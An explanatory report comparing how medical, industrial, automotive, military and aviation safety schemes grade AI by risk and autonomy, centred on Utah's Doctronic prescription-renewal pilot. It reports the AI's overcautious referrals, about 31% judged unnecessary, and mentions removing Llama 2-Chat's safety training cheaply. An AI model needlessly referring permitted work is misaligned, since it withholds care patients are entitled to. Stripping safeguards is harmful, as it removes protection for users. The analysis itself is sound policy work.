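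Model risk determines how rigorous the supporting work must be. V&V 40 divides that work into 13 factors, including the quality of the code, the accuracy of the inputs and how closely the validation tests resemble the intended use. A team sets a goal for each factor. A rough comparison with data may be enough for a simulation that only supports a bench test, but a simulation that replaces the bench test needs a much more demanding comparison.

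The FDA adapted the method in a January 2025 draft guidance on AI that produces evidence for decisions about the safety, effectiveness or quality of drugs. The draft has seven steps:

1. Define the question.
2. Define the model's context of use.
3. Assess model risk.
4. Plan how to establish that the output is credible for that use.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
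7. Decide whether the model is adequate for the use.

In one of the draft's examples, a company wants to use a model to identify trial participants at low risk of a drug's life-threatening side effect. Those participants could go home after a dose instead of staying in hospital for monitoring. The model's output alone would determine who goes home, so its influence is high. A participant wrongly sent home could have the reaction far from treatment, so the consequence is also high, which makes the model risk high. In another example, a model checks the amount of liquid in vials of an injectable drug. A wrong amount could still harm patients, but staff also measure a sample of vials independently before release, which reduces the model's influence and therefore the model risk.

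This scheme deals more directly than the other medical schemes with whether the same score can justify both advice and action. A wrong apixaban decision has the same consequence whoever makes it. The model's influence is moderate if a doctor weighs its recommendation against the patient's records and blood tests, and high if the model renews the prescription by itself. Evidence that is enough to let the model advise may not be enough to let it act alone.

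The method has two weaknesses for this purpose. People judge the model's influence, usually in words such as "low" or "high", so a company can easily describe a doctor who approves nearly everything as a strong independent check. The team that uses the model also sets the pass mark, subject to the regulator's agreement. The FDA wrote its draft for evidence submitted about drugs, so it doesn't govern a product that treats patients directly, although the same reasoning applies.

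### Chatbots offered as information

A health chatbot can stay in a low class, or outside device law, if its maker presents it as a source of information. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, it described the product as support for medical care and said it was not for diagnosis or treatment. In its proposal to the state of Utah, attached to the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the health technology company Doctronic similarly describes its free chatbot as a way to receive information and better understand one's health. Users who want care can pay $39 for a video visit with a doctor.

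The US exemption for decision support doesn't cover these products, because it applies only to software for healthcare providers. Makers can instead rely on an exclusion for software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. The FDA also has a policy of not regulating low-risk wellness products, which it kept in its January 2026 guidance update, according to ArentFox Schiff's *FDA Issues Updated Guidance on Low-Risk General Wellness Devices*. A disclaimer alone doesn't qualify a product for either route. JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* warns that labelling, marketing claims or functions that suggest clinical decision-making can bring a product back under FDA oversight.

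Depending on what the user types, a general-purpose chatbot can suggest an earlier bedtime, which is clearly on the safe side of that line, and in the same conversation tell the user to stop taking apixaban, which is hard to describe as wellness. Covington criticises the FDA's January decision-support guidance for not addressing patient-facing tools or AI, so makers have little official help with the cases in between.

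There is a reasonable case for light rules for patient-facing chatbots. People already look up symptoms in books and search engines, which need no approval, and Doctronic points out that all but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary care doctors in at least part of the county. Someone who asks a chatbot to explain a diagnosis at night may have no better source. But US law exempts decision support because a trained reader can check it. Patients usually can't, and a mistake could harm their health, whereas the Air Canada customer stood to lose only money.

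A device's class also doesn't reflect how often the device is used. Doctronic told Utah that its system had handled more than 14 million chats. If a hypothetical one in 10,000 of those chats led to harmful advice, that would be more than 1,400 cases.

### Utah's automatic renewals

Under a Utah pilot that began in January 2026, Doctronic's AI has moved from providing information to renewing prescriptions. State and federal laws don't technically allow this, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but Utah waived its requirements and the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene. The waiver covers only specified state rules, and other state and federal laws still apply. It is therefore still unclear how the FDA would class the system.

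A patient proves their identity and uploads a photo of the medicine's label. The AI checks the prescription against Surescripts, a prescription database, and asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, symptoms and recent laboratory tests. It then renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician. It can't start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance.

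The agreement introduces automation in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, physicians review every decision afterwards. After that, they review a sample of 5–10% each month. (Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* instead describes the second phase as a 10% sample.) The model stays the same throughout, but its use changes from advisory to acting after patient 250. The agreement lists measures for each phase, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no pass mark for any of them.

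It also applies the same phases to all 192 drugs on its list, which range from vitamin E and folic acid to apixaban and flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug that can itself cause dangerous rhythms. On the IMDRF grid, automatic renewal would be in category II for a minor vitamin deficiency and at least category III for apixaban. The agreement counts patients regardless of drug, so most of the first 250 could be renewing allergy tablets, and the physicians might see only a handful of apixaban cases before automation begins. Separate phases for each group of drugs would avoid this but slow the pilot.

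Doctronic's application cited a study of 500 urgent-care consultations in which the AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases and its treatment plan aligned in 99.2%. Diagnosing a new complaint is a different task from deciding whether a long-term drug is still safe, so the pilot's own results are better evidence. Fierce Healthcare reports that over the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. The AI referred the remaining 28% of requests to a physician, who considered 69% of these referrals appropriate and 31% too cautious.

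Out of every 100 requests, then, the AI recommended about six renewals that the first physician questioned, about two of which neither physician accepted. It also made about nine unnecessary referrals. The 97% figure probably overstates how well the AI performed. The second physician saw only cases that the first had questioned, so the extra review could only raise the agreement rate. All the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, although the state has started an independent review. They judged each case on the information the AI had gathered, so they could easily miss a problem the AI hadn't asked about.

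The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) considers that last problem and examines whether to make the pilot conditional on access to the patient's existing health record. It compares such access with the information clinicians ordinarily have when they renew a prescription. That is a fair baseline, because clinicians often renew without seeing the patient, but it makes the result depend on how good ordinary practice is.

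The figures measure agreement with physicians rather than harm to patients. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents, and Doctronic had rated its disagreements with physicians as "minor-to-moderate risk" at worst. Outside testers attacking the system found potential vulnerabilities, though the state judged that the safeguards greatly limit the danger to typical users. The state did not yet have robust evidence of benefit. Even if all 250 patients had one renewal each with no errors, the results could not rule out a serious error rate of about 1%.

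Doctronic mainly argues that patients are also harmed when they can't get their medicine. Its co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that failure to take medicines as prescribed causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States, and attributed about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription. It is right to compare the AI's risks with those of delay, since a late apixaban renewal can also harm the patient. Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) gives a more limited reason, describing each such agreement as a controlled test of whether a company can use AI safely enough to merit temporary relief from the rules. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the state said of the needless referrals that "overcaution is appropriate and welcome" in a new system and that it was in no hurry to reduce it.

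The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which learned of the agreement only after it was made, asked the state to suspend the pilot. It argued that renewing a prescription is a clinical decision that requires reassessing the dose, side effects, drug interactions and whether the medicine still works. The state refused, partly because physicians were still reviewing every renewal, but that answers the objection only for the first phase. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) also reported that none of the five AI specialists overseeing the programme was a doctor, although the state has since formed a joint working group with the board.

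Other critics accept AI prescribing in principle but want firmer conditions. TechTarget cites Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania, who wants AI to be licensed under common standards of readiness, and Michelle Mello of Stanford, who warns of "scope creep", where a company may change a tool substantially after adoption without the scrutiny it faced at the start. Doctronic already hopes to add drugs once the system has proved safe, and its other co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, said it could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. Such tuning would reduce needless referrals but could also let through more renewals that a physician would have stopped, so the five-month figures would no longer describe the system in use.

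The pilot was still in its first phase after seven months, but Utah has continued to expand the programme. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reported three more pilots in October that could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review.

In November, Utah published a draft law that would classify clinical AI by what it does before a clinician decides. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes three classes. An assistive system takes no clinical action until a licensed provider decides. A directive system acts before review under an approved written protocol. An autonomous system diagnoses, treats or prescribes without meaningful review. Review is meaningful only if a provider evaluates the specific output for the specific patient before the patient receives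 it, and has the authority to change or reject it. Review doesn't count if it covers only a sample, happens afterwards, or is done by a clinician with too many cases or too little time or information.

Under these definitions, Doctronic's first phase would be assistive if its physicians had enough time and information to judge each renewal. Its later phases would not be assistive, because renewals would be reviewed only afterward or by sample. The draft would allow directive and autonomous systems only under individual agreements like Doctronic's, so any limit on their error rates would still have to come from those agreements.

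## Safety integrity levels in industry and cars

Medical device classes rank products by the harm a failure could cause, but they don't include a tolerable failure rate. Engineers who protect factories, chemical plants and railways use a standard that does, IEC 61508 from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). It has four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with its own range of failure rates. Carmakers use a related standard, ISO 26262, which takes account of whether the driver could prevent an accident.

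Both standards deal with functional safety, the part of safety that depends on equipment responding correctly to its inputs. In an example from IEC (2004), a sensor that cuts power to an electric motor before it overheats provides functional safety, but heat-resistant insulation doesn't, even though it can protect against the same hazard.

### From a hazard to a level

Engineers identify a hazard and estimate how often it would cause harm without protection. The people responsible for the plant then decide what frequency they can tolerate. If the estimate is higher, a safety function has to reduce the frequency of harm to the tolerable level. A safety function is an action, usually automatic, that keeps equipment in a safe state or returns it to one.

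Suppose the pressure in a chemical tank rises too high once every 10 years, and would burst the tank each time if nothing intervened. The plant can tolerate one burst in 10,000 years. Its safety function is to shut the feed valve when a sensor detects high pressure. The highest acceptable probability that this function fails when needed is:

tolerable frequency ÷ frequency without protection = (1/10,000) ÷ (1/10) = 0.001

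The function must therefore work at least 999 times in 1,000, which cuts the risk a thousandfold. Rausand, in *Reliability of Safety Systems*, gives the range for each level:

| Level | Average probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to below 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to below 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ |
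| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to below 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ |

A probability of exactly 0.001 is at the strictest end of SIL 2. But a function can fail almost once in 100 demands and still be SIL 2, and at that rate the tank would burst about once in 1,000 years. The plant should therefore specify either SIL 3, which always meets the target, or SIL 2 with 0.001 written into the requirement.

A safety function can be less reliable if other protection also reduces the risk. If a pressure-relief valve independently prevents nine bursts out of ten, the shut-off function's failure probability can be as high as 0.01. Rausand counts such protection as a layer only if it addresses the specific hazard, shares no potential cause of failure with the other layers, is dependable and can be checked regularly. An alarm can also count as a layer if the operator has a defined response to it.

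The middle column of the table applies to functions that the plant needs at most once a year, and at most twice as often as staff test them. The right-hand column applies to functions in more frequent or continuous use, which is how most AI systems run. As a rough comparison, if an AI ran around the clock and renewed 1,000 prescriptions a month, even SIL 1 would allow it only about seven dangerous failures per million renewals. A flawless first phase of the Utah pilot could not have ruled out a serious error rate of about 1%, more than a thousand times that limit.

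IEC 61508 doesn't set the tolerable frequency. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that democratic institutions should set it for AI, and that AI companies have been setting their own limits where none exist. They cite Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of nuclear risk analysis, who held that in a democracy the technologist's job ends with quantifying the risk. Starr proposed limiting deaths from nuclear power to at most one a year per 10,000 people.

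Khlaaf and Myers West also reject average human performance as the benchmark for safety-critical AI, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. This is a good reason not to rely on comparing error rates alone. Even if a system errs as often as a doctor, it could make mistakes that no pharmacist would think to look for. The doctor's error rate is still a useful baseline.

### A level belongs to a function in its setting

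Manufacturers often describe a sensor or valve as "SIL 3 capable", meaning that the part could support a SIL 3 function. The label doesn't guarantee that a function using the part will reach SIL 3. According to the IEC 61508 definition, as reproduced by the OPC Foundation, an industrial standards group, a safety integrity level "is not a property of a system, subsystem, element or component".

A safety function built from SIL 3 parts may not reach SIL 3 itself, because the parts' failure probabilities add up. Suppose a plant buys a sensor, a controller and a valve with failure probabilities of 0.0004, 0.0002 and 0.0008, all in the SIL 3 range. The function fails if any of the three fails, so its failure probability is about 0.0014, which is only SIL 2.

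Each part's failure probability also depends on how often the plant tests it. If a part develops hidden faults at a rate of λ per hour and staff test it every τ hours, it is out of action about λτ/2 of the time. A valve that develops one hidden fault per million hours has a failure probability of about 0.004 if staff test it every year, which supports SIL 2, and about 0.04 if they test it every ten years, which supports only SIL 1.

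A part that is suitable on paper can also be installed incorrectly, as Omron, which makes automation equipment, points out. EEMUA, an association of companies that use industrial equipment, accepts "SIL X" as shorthand for a part's capability, but says that engineers must analyse the complete loop to determine the function's level.

Like the label on the valve, a model's test score covers only one part of the system, not the tools, data and checks around it. But the valve's label should come with more information than most model scores do. EEMUA expects the supplier to provide failure figures for stated test intervals, a list of the ways the part can fail, and an account of how the supplier avoided design faults.

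IEC 61508 can cover systems that only give advice. The IEC's guide lists decision-support tools as examples of safety-related systems if their errors affect safety, and it counts any critical actions of a human operator as part of the system. According to the guide, if one system performs several safety functions, the whole system must meet the highest safety integrity level that any of them needs, unless the functions are sufficiently independent. If a hospital used one model both to block dangerous doses and to remind staff about overdue blood tests, it would have to hold the model to the stricter requirement for both jobs or separate them.

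### When a driver can intervene

ISO 26262 has four automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs), from A to D, with D the strictest. In *Functional Safety Considerations for Foundational Steering Systems*, Becker, Brewer and colleagues explain that analysts rate each hazard for severity, exposure and controllability. Exposure is how often the car is in a situation where the failure would be dangerous. Controllability is how likely the driver or someone else on the road is to avoid the harm. Hazards below level A need only ordinary quality management.

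The standard provides a table for combining the ratings, but adding them gives the same answer. Severity runs from S1 to S3, exposure from E1 to E4 and controllability from C1 to C3, with higher numbers worse. A total of 7 gives ASIL A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D. (A rating of zero on any of the three means the hazard needs no ASIL.)

Suppose a lane-centring system, which steers to keep a car in its lane, suddenly steers out of the lane at motorway speed. Someone could die, so the severity is S3, and cars spend much of their time at such speeds, so the exposure is E4. If a driver who is watching the road can nearly always steer back, the controllability is C1. The total is 8, which makes the hazard ASIL B. If the same fault occurs while the driver is looking at a phone and can't react in time, the controllability becomes C3, the total rises to 10 and the hazard becomes ASIL D.

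A study for NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, rated five hazards of a generic lane-centring system. With an engaged driver, the ratings ranged from B to D. All five were D if the driver might not be engaged or if the car did the monitoring itself. Partly automated cars, which steer and control their speed while the driver watches, got the lower ratings only if their design ensured that the driver stayed engaged. Becker and colleagues point out that people find it hard to stay engaged when all they have to do is watch, so telling drivers to pay attention isn't enough.

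Controllability is the closest that any of these schemes comes to a catch rate. In ISO 26262's guidance, C1 means that about 99% or more of drivers could avoid the harm, C2 means 90–99%, and C3 means less than 90%. Moving from C1 to C3 raises the share of failures that cause harm from at most 1% to more than 10%. The standard's target rate for random hardware failures falls by a similar factor, from below 10⁻⁷ per hour at ASIL B to below 10⁻⁸ per hour at ASIL D.

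The scale is less useful at its upper end, because C3 covers both a driver who would prevent 85% of accidents and a car with no driver, although the same faults would cause nearly seven times as many accidents in the second case. Someone setting a threshold for an AI system that acts alone should use the measured catch rate where there is one. Drivers can also make things worse. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI in functional safety, gives the example of a driver who hasn't noticed black ice and takes over because the car seems to be driving too cautiously.

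### Random failures and design faults

Valves wear out, and two of the same design usually do so at different times. Engineers call this random hardware failure, and they can estimate its rate by recording how often many similar parts fail. A systematic failure comes from a mistake in the design, specification, software or operating procedures. It recurs whenever the same conditions trigger it, until someone corrects the mistake. Installing a spare valve protects against wear, but running a second copy of a program doesn't protect against its bugs, because both copies have them.

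The failure rates in the SIL table are targets for the whole function, but the calculations engineers use to check them mainly cover random hardware failure. For software, engineers instead follow prescribed development methods, which become more demanding at higher levels. For example, IEC 61508 strongly recommends that tests run every statement in a program at SIL 2 and above, and every branch at SIL 3 and above. A draft of the next edition, described in BSI's *BS EN IEC 61508-3 ED3*, keeps this graded approach. "SIL 3 software" therefore means that the developers used the methods for SIL 3, not that anyone measured a failure rate below one in 1,000.

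The methods assume that engineers specify what a program should do and then write code that does it. But a neural network's behaviour comes mostly from numbers that the computer adjusts during training. Khlaaf (2023) writes in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that the design of a model "determines only how it learns, but not what it will learn". The code that uses the trained numbers does little except multiply and add, so a single input can run nearly all of it. A developer could therefore meet the coverage requirement with one test and learn almost nothing about the model's answers.

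Khlaaf concludes that engineers shouldn't assess AI with techniques made for random hardware failure, because these techniques don't reveal the design problems that cause its errors. Khlaaf is right about finding faults, but error rates are still useful. Suppose the refund model wrongly rejects every claim written in Portuguese, and 2% of the shop's claims are in Portuguese. The fault is systematic, but the shop can still measure the 2% error rate it causes. That rate depends on the mix of customers, so it could rise to 30% if the shop starts selling in Brazil, without any change to the model.

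TR 5469 takes a similar position. It notes that an AI model's output can look random even when the model always gives the same answer to the same input. It also describes extending the statistical treatment of hardware to AI as a relatively new approach. The developer has to measure the error rate and also look for patterns in the errors, because a fault that affects 2% of all claims may affect every claim from one group of customers.

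ISO 26262 has a related gap because it covers only malfunctions. If a lane-centring model mistakes a line of tar for a lane marking while every component works as designed, the error is not a malfunction under the standard. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers such performance limits.

### Standards for AI in safety functions

ISO and the IEC published TR 5469 in January 2024, and the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted it unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The report sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology under existing safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, such as extra testing and monitoring. For Class III, no known methods reduce the risk enough. According to the report, deep learning models are likely to be in Class II or III.

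The report also grades how a safety system uses the AI. At level A1 the AI can make automated decisions within the system, while at A2 it can't, for instance because it only runs diagnostics. Levels B1 and B2 cover AI that engineers use during development. At level C the AI affects the safety function only indirectly, and at level D it is separated well enough that it can't affect the function.

The difference between A1 and A2 is close to that between acting and advisory use, but the report treats the two levels almost the same. For Class II, it calls for "an appropriate set of requirements" at both levels and leaves the details to each application. For Class III, it has no adequate set of requirements at either level, so a model in that class shouldn't even run diagnostics inside a safety system. Existing methods are enough for Class III only at level D.

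This suggests using an ordinary safety function to limit what the AI can do. A hospital could let a model propose infusion rates and fit the pump with a fixed maximum rate that the model can't change. Engineers could give this limit a SIL in the usual way. The limit would stop a dose ten times too large, but not a normal dose for the wrong patient, so it helps only with errors that a simple rule can detect.

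The AI can also make the safety function act more often. Suppose a new AI controller in the chemical plant lets the pressure rise too high once a year instead of once every 10 years. The shut-off function still fails once in 1,000 demands, but the tank would now burst once in 1,000 years instead of once in 10,000. TR 5469's example of level C is a change in how often a safety system has to act, so separating the AI's software from the shut-off valve isn't enough to put the AI at level D.

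TR 5469 provides information but sets no requirements. A successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to set them. ISO/IEC registered the first part, on requirements, as a project in May 2024. The third part, with worked examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC.

The revision of IEC 61508 is further along. The final vote on Part 1 (general requirements) of the third edition closed on 13 November 2026. IEC (2026) lists a clarification of how the standard covers AI among the main changes. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development*, written before the vote, gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. Until then, engineers have to use the 2010 edition.

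The draft scope in BSI's *BS EN IEC 61508-1 ED3* covers Class I technology, and Class II only in combination with TS 22440. If the IEC publishes the new edition before TS 22440 is finished, developers of Class II systems will have to rely on an incomplete set of documents. The draft also allows a SIL for the hardware that runs AI of any class. A SIL 3 computer could therefore run a neural network, but the SIL would apply only to the computer.

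In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, which covers safety and AI in road vehicles. It adapts the approach of ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI components. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue before there is enough agreement for a full standard.

### Setting the operating domain first

Khlaaf wrote the 2023 paper at the security company Trail of Bits and posted it to a research archive in 2026. The models it discusses, such as GPT-3, are long out of date, but its main argument doesn't depend on a model's capability. How likely a hazard is and how much harm it would do both depend on where and how people use the system. A model with no defined use has too many possible hazards to assess.

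Khlaaf's solution comes from self-driving cars. Their developers define an operational design domain, the conditions in which a car should work properly. A car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe in a city or in snow. For AI in general, Khlaaf proposes describing the domain in five categories:

- the application, such as healthcare or finance
- the people involved, including users, the people the data describes and any human reviewers
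- the parts of the system through which a hazard could arise, such as training data, source code or the user interface
- the characteristics, such as race or disability, that could put some people at greater risk
- the assets at stake, such as data, money or equipment

Assessors then go through the combinations and record what could go wrong in each. In one of the paper's examples, a skin cancer model trained mostly on pale skin misses cancers on darker skin. An average accuracy score could hide this fault, but an assessor who has to consider race would look for it. Assessors rate the likelihood and severity of each hazard, add safeguards, and repeat the process until the remaining risk is acceptable.

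Khlaaf also distinguishes safety from doing the job well. An ordinary requirement for a self-driving car is that it gets into the correct lane before a turn. The safety requirement is that it mustn't cross a lane boundary if this would make another road user, travelling at a legal speed, brake, accelerate or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. A car could pass every test of the first requirement by forcing its way into the lane.

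Developers of general-purpose models therefore can't make one safety claim that covers every use. Khlaaf compares this with aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements rather than vehicles in general. Each intended use needs its own assessment, even if the model is the same. Much of this work falls to the company building the product, so the model's developer should at least share what it knows about the training data and the model's faults, as the valve's supplier does.

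An operating domain also has to be enforceable. Software in a self-driving car can check the car's location and prevent it from starting outside the permitted area. A chatbot with an open text box has no such boundary, because users can ask about anything. The Utah pilot's fixed list of drugs sets a boundary, but it ranges from folic acid to flecainide, which is too broad to count as one domain for risk assessment.

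Khlaaf gives no method for estimating the likelihood of each hazard, and describes this as an unsolved problem for AI. The problem is easier in a defined domain, because testers know which cases to sample and can count failures among them. For apixaban, they could test renewals for patients with failing kidneys separately from other renewals, and set a tolerable failure rate for each group.

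## Rules that grade how much the software controls

The US armed forces and Europe's aviation regulator both grade software partly by how much it controls. The same program generally needs more evidence behind it if it flies an aircraft than if it advises the pilot, even if an error could cause the same crash in either role.

### The military matrix

The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E, rates most hazards by severity and probability. For software it replaces probability with control, on the grounds that the failure probability of a single software function is hard to determine and can't come from historical data. There are five control categories:

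- **Autonomous:** the software controls hardware, and nothing can reliably detect a fault and step in before the accident.
- **Semi-autonomous:** the software controls hardware, but independent safety mechanisms have time to step in. This category also covers software that displays information on which an operator must act immediately.
- **Redundant fault-tolerant:** the software issues commands that a person or another system must complete, or it supplies information for critical decisions. Either way, several independent protections cover each hazardous condition.
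- **Influential:** the software gives an operator safety-related information, but the operator doesn't have to act to avoid an accident.
- **No safety impact:** the software neither controls safety-related hardware nor supplies safety-related information.

Severity has four categories. A catastrophic failure could kill someone or cost at least $10 million, while a negligible one would cost nobody a day's work and less than $100,000. Each combination of control and severity has a software criticality index, with 1 the most demanding:

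| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Redundant fault-tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Index 4 requires safety-specific testing. At index 3 the testing must be in-depth, and the team must also analyse the software's requirements and architecture. Index 2 adds analysis of the design, and index 1 adds analysis of the code. Index 5 requires nothing more once safety engineers have confirmed that the software doesn't affect safety.

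This matrix comes from the 2012 text. The department issued an amended version, Change 1, in September 2023, and GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), lists it as current. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, connect the amendment with a plan to reduce harm to civilians and report that a working group found 62 gaps in the standard. The group could recommend a revision, to become MIL-STD-882F, or a switch to a non-government standard. AcqNotes, a guide to US defence purchasing, includes AI and autonomous weapons among the hazards a programme must assess, but the 2012 matrix treats AI like any other software.

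### One hazard in two rows

Suppose a program plans low-altitude routes for a military aircraft. A bad route could lead into a hillside, so the severity is catastrophic. At first the program only suggests a route before take-off, and the crew compares it with their own charts and can ignore it. This puts the program in the "influential" category, which at this severity gives it index 3. The team has to analyse its requirements, such as the minimum height above the ground, and its architecture, including how terrain data reaches the planner. It also has to run in-depth safety tests, which might include steep valleys and out-of-date terrain data.

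The air force then connects the planner to the autopilot for flights at a height and speed that leave the crew no time to correct a bad turn. The program is now autonomous and has index 1, so the team must analyse the design and the code as well. The matrix describes the testing for index 3 and index 1 in the same words, but under the standard's guidance the tests should be more rigorous at index 1. Suggestions include making components fail on purpose, feeding in out-of-range values and having independent testers repeat the work.

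The change would be larger for a critical hazard than for a catastrophic one. The index would go from 4 (testing alone) to 1 (the full set of analyses). For a negligible hazard, it would stay at 4.

If the planner were a neural network, moving from index 2 to index 1 would add cost but little assurance, because a neural network's code reveals so little about its behaviour.

The index also doesn't limit how often the planner may be wrong. To set that limit, the team has to return to the Department of Defense's ordinary risk matrix, which covers the whole hazard. In the standard's example figures, a "remote" accident has a probability between one in a million and one in 1,000, and an "improbable" one is rarer. A catastrophic accident is a serious risk if remote and a medium risk if improbable. The team can choose a tolerable accident rate on this scale and work back from it to a limit on the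 planner's error rate, as engineers do for a safety integrity level.

The matrix sets how much evidence a programme should have, but a programme can still go ahead without the required analysis. If the work for index 1 is incomplete, the team must record the software's contribution as a high risk. The programme manager then either pays for the work or prepares a formal case for accepting the risk, which a user representative must also agree to.

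### Europe's levels for AI in aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has a scale made for AI. EASA defined Levels 1 to 3 in the second issue of its concept paper on AI, published in March 2024, and its current scheme adds a Level 0:

| Level | What the AI does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information in the background | Does not deal with the AI directly |
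| 1A | Adds to what the person can perceive | Decides and acts |
| 1B | Helps the person choose a decision or action | Decides and acts |
| 2A | Carries out tasks assigned in advance | Oversees and can override |
| 2B | Shares a goal with the person, and the two can reassign tasks as they go | Oversees and can override |
| 3A | Decides and acts | Safeguards from a distance |
| 3B | Decides and acts | Has no part in the operation |

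In one of EASA's examples of Level 2B, the AI manages an aircraft's speed during descent while the pilot manages its attitude and trim.

EASA's requirements grow with the AI level and with criticality. Some objectives apply at every AI level, while others start at 1B or 2A, or apply only at 2B. For aircraft equipment, aviation engineers express criticality as a development assurance level from D up to A, the level for equipment whose failure could destroy the aircraft. Depending on the assurance level, an objective may be optional, expected, or expected with an independent check. The objectives include quantifying how much worse the model might perform on new data and including a monitor that detects inputs outside the conditions the model was designed for.

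EASA treats the two scales as largely independent and notes that even a Level 1A application can be safety-critical. This is the main difference from the military matrix, where a catastrophic hazard drops from index 1 to index 3 if the software only influences the crew. Under EASA's scheme, a planner that only suggests routes is Level 1B, but its assurance level depends on what a bad route could do to the aircraft.

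The 2024 paper also limited how critical a model's function could be. For aircraft equipment, EASA said it would initially limit models trained on labelled examples to assurance levels C and D, and models trained without labels to level D. Under these limits, EASA would not approve the planner, even as an adviser, if a wrong suggestion could destroy the aircraft.

None of this is binding yet. In November 2025 EASA proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which it presents as its response to the requirements of the EU's AI Act. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, a second proposal will link the specifications to existing aviation rules. The draft still limits criticality and doesn't allow safety-related systems to go on learning in service. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that humans must remain the sole decision-makers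 and warned against giving AI even limited authority in safety-critical work.

In June, EASA (2026) released the newest version of the concept paper, a proposed third issue, for comment until 12 August. It covers Level 3 for the first time, including operations with nobody present. According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog summary, the draft would let an independent oversight system replace the human monitor at Level 3. It would also lower the required assurance level by one step for AI that demonstrably makes flying safer overall, though never for the most catastrophic failures. The 2024 paper had ruled out any reduction for AI components.

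In September 2024 the US, UK and Canadian nuclear regulators published a joint paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. It similarly bases the care an AI system needs mainly on the system's autonomy and the consequences if it fails. A tool that sorts inspection photographs for an engineer would need far less care than one that adjusts a reactor's power. The paper sets out principles and creates no new legal requirements.

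### A proposal to tier access to frontier models

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, apply similar factors to the separate question of who may obtain a powerful general-purpose model. Their first tier is for learning, and anyone could use or download its deliberately limited models. The second is for research and development, with registration and monitoring that tighten as capability rises. The third is for the most capable systems, which only vetted organisations could use, through a service that logs their activity and can cut them off.

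An independent body would rate each system on its capability, its autonomy, the consequences of its domain, and its declared use and demonstrated safety. The autonomy scale runs from 0, for systems that only answer prompts, to 4, for systems that can acquire resources or change their own deployment. A level 3 system works for long periods with authority over outside actions, which pushes it towards the top tier even if its capability is moderate.

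The highest rating on any factor decides the tier. In the military matrix, low control can partly offset high severity, but here it can't. A model offered for operational use in aviation would be in the top tier even if it only gave advice. The rule is simple and hard to game, since a developer can't use a low rating on one factor to offset a high rating on another. But it doesn't account for how the factors combine. A system that rates 2 on all four factors is in the same tier as one that rates 2 on a single factor and 1 on the rest, although it could well be more dangerous.

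The proposal's evidence concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. Toh and Jain cite earlier experiments. In one, researchers stripped the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 70B, a 2023 model, using less than $200 of computing. This is good evidence that a test of the original model is a poor guide to how altered copies behave, but it doesn't show where the lines between tiers should go or that tiers would reduce harm. Toh and Jain ran no tests of their own, and they describe their curves of permitted access as illustrative. Their formula sets access at the widest level that keeps expected risk below a regulator's limit, but they offer no way to estimate that risk.

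Tiered access would also leave much of the deployment decision open. A vetted airline could use a top-tier model to summarise passenger complaints or to plan routes, but the tier wouldn't specify how accurate the model must be for either job. The range of possible uses also makes the domain rating hard to assign.

### When less control doesn't mean less risk

All these schemes assume, to some degree, that software with less control needs less scrutiny. This is usually sensible, but it fails if the person who gets the advice can't find out that it is wrong, or finds out too late to act.

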